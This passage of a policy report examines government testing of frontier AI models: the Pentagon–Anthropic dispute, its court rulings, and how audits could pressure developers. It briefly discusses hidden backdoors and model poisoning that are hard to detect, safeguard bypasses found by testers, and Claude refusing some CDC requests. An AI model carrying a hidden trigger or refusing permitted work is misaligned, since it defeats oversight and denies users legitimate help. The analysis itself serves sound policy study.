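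Semafor noted that Anthropic had offered Mythos to selected institutions to help them build defences. If both reports are right, its use spread from defence to attack within about two months. But the engineers' presence suggests that Anthropic agreed to at least some of this, and neither report says the access began with an audit. It is also unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in a live attack.

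The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that the UK's intelligence services had access to Mythos Preview through AISI, a testing body. If so, they may have been helping with the tests, which would be ordinary audit work, or using the model for their own tasks, possibly with Anthropic's permission. The report is very thin and doesn't make clear which.

The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because outsiders would have trouble finding one. CBS News notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to disclose whether a model went through the American testing framework. The public learned of the antennas in Iraq about three years after the relays went up, when government employees talked to a reporter.

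## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about access?

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models. He wanted permission to use them for every lawful military purpose, not to inspect them. When Anthropic refused to allow two kinds of use, the government, as a customer, put heavy pressure on the company without an audit.

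### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The best record of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

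The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy allowed some uses that the public one didn't, such as offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon didn't treat these bans as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

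In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

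On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

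The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

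OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance, kept humans responsible for the use of force, and left OpenAI in control of its own safety layer. Critics objected that the limits mostly repeated existing law. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had rushed the announcement and would revise the contract to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further contract change to use the service. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI tied them closely to current law and policy, while Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use.

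### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes; the law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | No, according to the majority |
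| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | The designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott were unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. It had also given the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She found the evidence thin. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. A different official should have written the risk assessment, and nobody had explained why milder measures wouldn't work. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon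 was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court considered a narrower question, and the Pentagon had to prove less. According to Steptoe's law-firm analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority looked only at whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. It was enough that Claude could fail the military when needed, whatever Anthropic intended. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

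Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, since a company that announces what its product won't do is very different from one that hides a flaw in it. However, an army with no substitute may lose a battle because of a disclosed limit just as easily as because of a hidden one, which is roughly why the majority considered motive irrelevant.

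The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. That may not reassure contractors much, since the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. A contractor that builds Claude into a Pentagon product still risks breaching its contract, despite the California ruling.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by the start of December. Morse (2026),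 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few of these requests.

### The department's case and the company's

The department's best argument is about its dependence on Anthropic. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its bans. If an attack were minutes away and officers believed only an autonomous weapon could respond fast enough, they would have to reach a company executive, explain a classified situation and wait for permission. Even a supplier with excellent judgement shouldn't have that control,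 which Hegseth called a "veto power" over military operations.

The department could also point to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the operation. Both incidents are weaker evidence than they first seem. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February deadline that the company had no objection to the operation. Still, the department could reasonably worry about what would happen if Anthropic objected to a future operation.

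Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the bans would have prevented little that the department wanted to do. The department objected mainly to letting a supplier write the rule and decide what it covered.

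Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, with Amodei telling the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company wasn't second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He also wrote publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

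Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles that no team of analysts would have time to write. A promise to follow the law wouldn't rule this out. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

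A developer knows better than almost anyone how often its model makes mistakes, so its warning about weapons should count for a lot, at least until the model improves. Its view on how much surveillance a democracy should permit deserves less deference because it has no comparable expertise there, though it doesn't need expertise to decline a sale. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out in May that the department had used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The department answered that ordinary procurement rules wouldn't keep Claude out of products that other contractors supplied. Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned the problem.

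### Did anyone ask to inspect the model?

Nothing in Judge Lin's detailed account of the negotiations suggests that the department asked for more access to examine Claude, or that Anthropic had obstructed a test. The department already ran acceptance tests, which are not audits, on each new Claude model before putting it into service. Lin's order says the department and outside cloud providers gave the model prompts that imitated its intended uses, then compared its behaviour with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests.

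In a declaration in the case on 24 March, Michael referred to the department's "audit for any malicious or unintended software intrusions to existing Anthropic technology". The department was checking software it already had, after designating the company. Lin observed that the government didn't claim this audit had found evidence of wrongdoing.

The fear that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude was much more prominent, and the government's account of it changed:

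- On 2 March, Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of military operations. The department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".
- On 17 March, in a declaration to the court, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.
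- On 24 March, his second declaration dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model.
- In later filings, the government said the threat was "model poisoning" and that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Its new concern was that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it.

The first version of the fear was unfounded on the evidence before the court. Anthropic supplied a finished copy of Claude Gov and couldn't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded only risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read, and it couldn't block anything. The two bans therefore existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic probably wouldn't have known unless someone told the company.

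OpenAI said the Pentagon had accepted a safety layer under OpenAI's control. This would give OpenAI more ongoing technical influence than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so it is hard to believe that a supplier's ability to interfere was the decisive problem. The Pentagon could reply that it trusted OpenAI more, and by the end of the California case its argument did depend mostly on trust.

The later version, about a model altered before delivery, is more plausible. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. He cited Anthropic's acknowledgement that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority's main concern was thus trained refusals, although the negotiations had been about the usage policy. A company can promise "all lawful uses" in a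 contract and still deliver a model that refuses some of them.

Lin replied to the same worry by pointing to the department's tests. Anthropic has to train a replacement for Claude instead of updating it like ordinary software, and the department can test and reject the replacement. These tests should catch a model that openly refuses military tasks, but they protect much less against a hidden trigger because, as Charnock and colleagues warned, backdoors are very hard to find from outside. On this narrow point, the technical research supports the department more than the California ruling suggests. But the same problem applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

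If hidden changes had been the main concern, the obvious remedy would have been closer inspection, such as of the model's internals or training records. Michael's memorandum doesn't discuss whether more testing could have reduced the risk. Hegseth's threat on 24 February to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because an unwilling supplier would have more reason to tamper with its product than a willing one.

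The Commerce Department's testing centre kept its agreement with Anthropic and its access to Mythos Preview, although some of the department's other offices removed the company's products from their systems in early March. Officials apparently read Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology as still allowing them to test it. Anthropic didn't withhold its models from the testers in protest, and in April it discussed with the White House how they might work together on Mythos.

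### Pressure without an audit

The government could threaten Anthropic because the government buys AI and because many other companies depend on selling to the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

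The loss estimates come from Anthropic, and a company suing over harm has a reason to estimate it high. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but this shows little about what the measures would have done, because Lin had suspended them on 26 March. When the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's estimates and the court's description could both be accurate, because a ban on Claude in Pentagon work is much narrower than a ban on all business between Anthropic and anyone who sells to the Pentagon.

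The pressure didn't get the department what it asked for. Anthropic kept its two bans past the deadline and was still fighting the designation in court in November. The threat may have worked better on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and she concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Companies that give in quietly leave no court record, so it is hard to know how many developers have since accepted terms they would otherwise have refused.

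The government's later arguments also weakened the threat of designation as a bargaining tool. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by agreeing to his terms. The government's lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing wouldn't have prevented the designation. If that is right, a developer in the same position would have less reason to give in.

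Hegseth didn't need an audit to set the deadline, threaten the contract or announce the designation. The case therefore can't show that giving testers access to a model exposes its developer to this sort of pressure. Someone who blames an audit for a developer's concession has to show that the audit let the government do something it couldn't already do as a customer.

The litigation suggests that an audit might have given the government more evidence. The government lost in California partly because it had almost none. It won in Washington partly because the majority gave weight to Claude's refusals at the CDC, and capability testers routinely encounter refusals. If officials had been able to use the Commerce Department's test records, they might have found many more examples for Michael's four-page memorandum, though there is no sign that they tried.

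## How could an audit be used to pressure a developer?

Any useful audit puts some pressure on the developer. If testers show that a model can help people break into hospital networks, the developer should face consequences for releasing it unchanged. The worry is that officials could use the same finding to demand unrelated concessions, such as a cheaper government contract or an end to the developer's public criticism of the government.

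Pressure is proper when officials ask the developer to fix the flaw the audit found, or to hold the model back until it has. It is improper when they demand a concession that wouldn't reduce the risk the audit found. It is also improper when the finding or the penalty depends on who the developer is, so that officials would have let a rival with the same test result go ahead.

### Related demands, unrelated demands and mixed cases

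American land-use law has a similar test. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to build on 3.7 acres, mostly wetland, and offered to give up the right to develop his other 11. The local water district told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a demand must have a "nexus" and "rough proportionality" to the effects of the building, even if the agency asks for money instead of land. The Court was worried that agencies could coerce applicants, because a permit is often worth far more to them than the property the agency wants.

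The rule is a useful way to think about audits, though it covers only land permits and no American developer needs a permit to release a model. Suppose testers find that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user writes in a rare language. Asking for a better filter in that language has a clear nexus to the finding, while asking for free use of the model by the tax authority has none. Requiring a year-long delay would have a nexus but would be out of proportion if engineers could fix the flaw in a week.

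People can disagree about whether a demand is related to what an audit found. After testing a model's hacking ability, officials might ask the developer to guard its weights better. That request follows from the test if they measured what the model can do without safeguards, because a thief could run it that way, but if they found a hole in a classifier, better protection for the weights won't close it.

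A harder case is a real flaw that officials pursue selectively. By the end of 2025, AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so an agency that wanted to embarrass one developer probably wouldn't need to invent anything. It could abuse its access by testing that developer thoroughly and publishing accurate findings while leaving the others alone.

An agency can also have fair reasons to treat developers differently. If it has only thirty testers, it makes sense to start with the most capable model. A developer that hid its last incident deserves a closer look than one that reported it. These differences are relevant to risk, unlike a developer's politics or its lawsuits against the government. Motives can be hard to judge, because an official may sincerely fear a model and also dislike the company that made it. Outsiders can more easily judge the agency's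 actions by comparing how it handled similar results from other developers, but only if they can see those results.

### The routes

Imagine a developer that gives government testers a model on 1 February and plans to release it on 1 March.

The simplest way to pressure a developer is to delay the audit. Suppose that in the last week of February, the testers say their results are inconclusive and ask for more time. They may be right. No American law requires the developer to wait, but it does, because releasing a model during a national security review would look reckless and the developer would have to explain the decision if something then went wrong. A few days later, an official from another office calls about a stalled contract and mentions, without making an explicit threat, that everyone hopes the testing will finish soon.

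The testers could also finish on time and show the developer a draft of an adverse finding. If a model attacked off-limits targets in 3 runs out of 100, the report could truthfully say that the model "rarely exceeded its instructions" or that it "carried out unauthorised attacks". An official could hint that the wording is still open and then bring up another subject, implying that cooperation there would get the developer milder wording. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Such opportunities would make reports more accurate, but they would also give both sides time to bargain over a finding before it is final.

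Secret criteria make a finding hard to contest. If officials tell the developer that its model crossed a classified threshold, the developer can't rerun the test, point out a mistake or check whether a rival's model passed the same tasks. It also can't tell whether someone recently moved the threshold. Secrecy hurts honest officials too, because they can't show that they applied the same standard to everyone.

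Officials can favour or punish a developer by choosing whom to test and how closely. If an agency examines one company's models for a month before each release and a rival's for three days after, the first company will collect more adverse findings, even if its models are safer and every test is fair.

Officials can hurt a developer without issuing a report, by leaking a bad result or withholding a good one. An official might leak one alarming number two weeks before the developer sells shares to the public, when the developer can't give the context because it has promised to keep the details of the test confidential. If a bank won't buy the model until the government has reported on it, each week of delay puts the sale at risk. Deliberate delay is harder to detect than a leak, because a leak produces a news story that someone can investigate, while a report may be late only because the office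 is overworked.

Test records can also reach other agencies. A purchasing official may read a model's refusals in a test as proof that the supplier is unreliable, and a prosecutor or an export-control office may use the same files for other purposes. Some sharing is plainly right, since health officials should hear about a model that helps people make pathogens. But if a developer gives testers access to get advice and the records are later used in an unrelated dispute, it will probably show testers less next time.

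Officials can also use contracts or other benefits to obtain "voluntary" access. Levi and colleagues warn that companies outside the June framework risk losing government contracts, and Ropes & Gray adds that the choice of trusted partners could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models early. An agency buying a model for its hospitals can reasonably insist on testing it first, but it is much harder to justify refusing to buy an email assistant until its developer gives a spy agency unlimited use of an unreleased model.

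### What a threat of delay is worth

An illustrative example shows how much leverage a delay could give. None of the figures comes from a real case. A developer loses $20 million for each day its release is late. Officials want a concession, and the developer thinks that if it refuses, there is a 50 percent chance that the review will run 18 days over. The expected cost of refusing is:

0.5 × 18 days × $20 million = $180 million

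A developer that weighs only money will accept any demand that costs less than $180 million if accepting removes the threat. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the audit's finding is sound, so a developer with a safe model would pay as much as one with a dangerous model.

The threat is weaker if the developer could still face a delay after giving in. If accepting the demand only lowered the chance of delay from 50 to 20 percent, accepting would be worth at most $108 million to the developer, and if the chance stayed at 50 percent, it would be worth nothing.

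Rules about the audit change these numbers. The table shows the most that a developer would pay to escape an *unsound* finding.

| Rule | Chance of delay | Average delay if it happens | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 days | $180 million |
| Deadline: no more than 5 extra days | 50% | 5 days | $50 million |
| Appeal: a decision within 6 days | 50% | 8.4 days | $84 million |
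| Published criteria, which the model meets | 10% | 18 days | $36 million |
| Deadline and published criteria | 10% | 5 days | $10 million |

The average delay in the appeal row is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 8.4 days, assuming that an independent reviewer overturns an unsound finding 80 percent of the time. An appeal that took 18 days would not shorten the delay, which would already be over when the decision came. Published criteria help because the developer can test its own model against them beforehand, which makes it hard for officials to justify delaying a model that passes. The 10 percent is a guess at how often officials would delay such a model anyway.

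These rules have different effects on proper pressure. Suppose the finding is sound and the flaw would cost $80 million to fix. A developer facing an expected loss of $180 million will fix it. With a five-day deadline, the expected loss falls to $50 million, so the developer would rather risk the delay. An appeal doesn't weaken proper pressure, because a reviewer who upholds a sound finding leaves the expected loss at $180 million. Published criteria can strengthen it. If a model that fails them is certain to be 18 days late, the expected loss doubles to $360 million.

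Real developers care about more than money, and they expect to release more than one model. A developer that releases five models a year and gives in to a $100 million demand each time pays $500 million, so it might do better to refuse once, accept the delay and become known for refusing. A delay would also keep the model from agencies and hospitals that want it for their own defence. Officials would hate to cause that, so their threat to delay a release isn't very credible.

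### What American law says about informal threats

Officials who hint at a delay can say afterwards that the developer chose to cooperate. American courts have been willing to reject this defence since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for minors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the commission asked for cooperation in its notices, told distributors that the police had the lists too, and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police then followed up with the distributors.

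The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, and Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications weren't legally obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that one distributor, Silverstein, was "free" to ignore the notices, according to an excerpt from the opinion in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, but it still ruled that the system was unconstitutional informal censorship. A testing centre is in a similar position if it can't block a release but works closely with agencies that can punish the developer in other ways. The ruling still allowed officials to genuinely consult a business to help it obey the law, which describes most testing.

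The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is a closer parallel to an audit because it began with a real violation. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which had found that insurance promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, illegally covered intentional crimes. The NRA alleged that she then met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them her department would be less interested in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

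The Court held unanimously that the alleged deal, if it happened, was unconstitutional coercion. This was so whether Lloyd's took the offer as a threat or an inducement, and even though the NRA's insurance was illegal. Improper pressure can also leave violations in place, when a regulator offers to overlook them in return for a favour. Likewise, an official who dropped an adverse finding about a model in return for a favour would leave the public exposed to the flaw.

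Vullo's lawyer told the ABA Journal that the allegations about the Lloyd's meetings were false, and pointed out that the Court had to treat them as true at that stage of the case.

To tell coercion from persuasion, courts ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service lists four things that they often consider:

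- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

A casual remark by the director of the NSA would therefore count for more than the same remark by a junior tester.

The NRA won on the legal principle but couldn't collect damages. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune because earlier cases hadn't clearly established that regulatory action against other companies' business dealings could violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, nearly eight years after the NRA sued. This immunity protects officials from damages, so a developer could still ask a judge to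 end a delay.

The Second Circuit also distinguished coercion, which tries to change what someone does next, from retaliation, which punishes them for what they have already said. An agency would be coercing a developer if it held up a review until the developer stopped criticising the president, and retaliating if it delayed the review because the developer had criticised him last month. Judge Lin relied on a retaliation theory when she ruled for Anthropic in California.

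These cases protect speech, so they don't cover an official who delays a review to get a cheaper contract. The developer might instead invoke the wider doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", which stops the government from making people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit. In *Koontz*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that this doctrine applies even to a benefit the government was free to withhold. The doctrine might cover a demand for trade secrets, because they are property, but it probably wouldn't cover a demand for a discount on future work. A developer could also argue that the agency exceeded its powers, though a judge may find little to review in a voluntary scheme that produces no formal decision.

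Customers would have an even harder time challenging such pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who said that officials had pressed social media companies to remove content lost because they couldn't establish standing, the right to bring the case. Customers who believed that the government had forced a developer to change a model could face the same obstacle.

The law professor Tim Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that informal threats can work better than formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, for example just after a technology is invented. Frontier AI fits this description well. A rule about dangerous capabilities that took two years to write could be obsolete by the time it took effect, while a threat like "fix this or we will regulate you" can work in a week. Jerry Brito (2014), responding to Wu, criticises policymaking through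 threats that an agency has no power to enforce, and notes that agencies often use informal methods to avoid review and other forms of accountability.

Wu's argument seems right for a new hazard that nobody yet knows how to regulate. But it defends threats as a substitute for rules, so it doesn't easily justify "lower your price or we will keep testing". It also gets weaker with time, because Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in mature, settled industries.

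### Bank examiners and Operation Choke Point

Bank supervision shows how informal pressure can develop when inspectors have a long relationship with the companies they inspect. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many American banks. Its examiners often use what the agency calls "moral suasion" to get a bank to change its behaviour without a formal order. A banker who ignores their advice may worry that doing so will affect the bank's next examination.

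In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed Operation Choke Point, which would fight consumer fraud by targeting the banks and payment processors that fraudulent merchants relied on. The department issued 60 subpoenas in 2013. Critics thought officials were really trying to drive out lawful businesses they disliked, especially payday lenders, which make small short-term loans. The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014) said the operation had forced banks to drop a wide variety of lawful merchants. The committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), also a staff report, quoted an email saying that the FDIC's most senior examiners "literally cannot stand payday".

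Later inquiries were less damning, though they didn't clear the FDIC. The Justice Department's ethics office found no professional misconduct or improper targeting by the department's lawyers, according to TheBlaze's *Justice Dept Clears Itself of Wrongdoing, Says It Didn't Target Gun Companies* (2015). The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015) called the FDIC's role "inconsequential". In a sample of 23 banks, it found no pressure to drop any type of merchant on the FDIC's list of high-risk businesses, except payday lenders. FDIC officials had used moral suasion to discourage banks from processing payday lenders' payments. They didn't need an order to do this, because they acted on a "widely-held understanding" that the agency's leaders disliked the business.

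The inspector general also came across a clearer example of using an inspection as pressure. Three banks supervised by the FDIC offered refund anticipation loans, which are advances on a customer's tax refund. The FDIC thought the loans were risky and asked the banks to plan to stop making them. When they didn't, it sent hundreds of examiners on an unannounced review of 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather evidence to force one of the banks to stop. At another bank, an FDIC lawyer confronted the board. All three banks had stopped offering the loans by April 2012. In 2010 the FDIC had drafted a policy explaining its expectations, but it never finalised the policy.

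The inspector general concluded that the FDIC had acted within its legal authority but that how it used that authority needed further review. A later inquiry into the loans produced a 180-page report. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing, a critic of the FDIC called the agency's practices abusive and complained that only the executive summary was being made public.

In 2018, after Republican members of Congress demanded action, the FDIC hired the law firm Davis Polk to look again. Wainstein (2020), in *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants*, doubts that the inspector general could have found every case of pressure. The inspector general's staff had searched more than 423,000 emails with Outlook's standard search, and examiners had kept few written records of what they told banks. A former regional director remembered a superior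 telling him to make banks plan to stop serving payday lenders. The superior denied it, and the inspector general's report didn't try to settle who was right.

When the FDIC settled a lawsuit with payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that "certain employees" had acted inconsistently with its policies towards them. It remains unclear how often this happened or whether the agency's leaders directed it. Since 2015 the FDIC has required examiners to put in writing any instruction that a bank drop a customer.

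AI testers have much less power than bank examiners. The FDIC can order a bank to stop a practice, and a bank can't easily do without deposit insurance, while a developer can stop giving CAISI its models. But AI testing and bank examination share some conditions, including confidential access, frequent informal conversations and staff who may guess at what their superiors want. The refund loans also show how hard such cases are to judge. The loans may well have been bad for customers, and the FDIC may have been right to want them gone, but it examined the tax preparers to support a conclusion it had already reached.

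### How much would an audit add?

A government that wants to hurt a developer has stronger tools than a slow review. It can cancel contracts, restrict exports or label the company a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic, without testing a model. This is a good reason to doubt that audits are the main danger. However, the public usually learns of such measures, and a judge can suspend them. Officials need no statute to finish a review 18 days late, and the delay may leave the developer no decision to challenge. Audits would therefore be most useful to officials who want a modest concession without a public fight.

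A developer pressured through an audit can go to court or to the press. The press is probably the better option, since a short delay will usually be over before a judge rules. But the developer needs evidence to show reporters, and a late review isn't much of a story. A developer with a dangerous model also has an incentive to claim that the officials are biased. If outsiders can't see the finding or the criteria, they can't tell a justified complaint from a cynical one, and an agency might drop a valid finding to avoid the dispute.

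Safety oversight also needs a credible threat. If officials can't penalize a developer that ignores a finding, the developer may fix only the flaws that are cheap to fix. In the example above, removing the threat of delay would protect a developer with a safe model from a $180 million shakedown, but it would also let one with a dangerous model skip the $80 million repair. It seems better to keep the threat but have it end when the developer fixes the flaw. Officials would then have nothing left to trade for an unrelated concession.

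## Have governments used model testing as pressure?

No public case shows a government using an adverse audit to win an unrelated concession from a developer. The closest case began in June 2026, when a report from Amazon, not a government audit, led the American government to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Government testers then helped decide when the models could return.

Four other episodes from 2026 involve tests, early access or incidents. The same questions apply to each. Was there a test, and who ran it? What did officials demand, and was it related to the test results? Could the developer contest it?

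### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block hacking. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that slipped through would probably still be harmless.

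Government testers had tried to break these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government was notified of the launch date several times and didn't object. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval.

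Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An Anthropic source said the government cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amodei then argued in three calls with senior officials that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a general one, but did not persuade them.

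Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

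Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The government seems to have wanted this. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Who had tested what

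Amazon's researchers tested the finished product with its safeguards on and told Anthropic what they found. Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a scheduled call about something else. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials sought an outside opinion, though this would still be very different from an announced audit. At least five other companies also called officials with concerns.

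It is less clear what the government itself tested before it acted. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and the administration felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention, which could have been before or after the letter.

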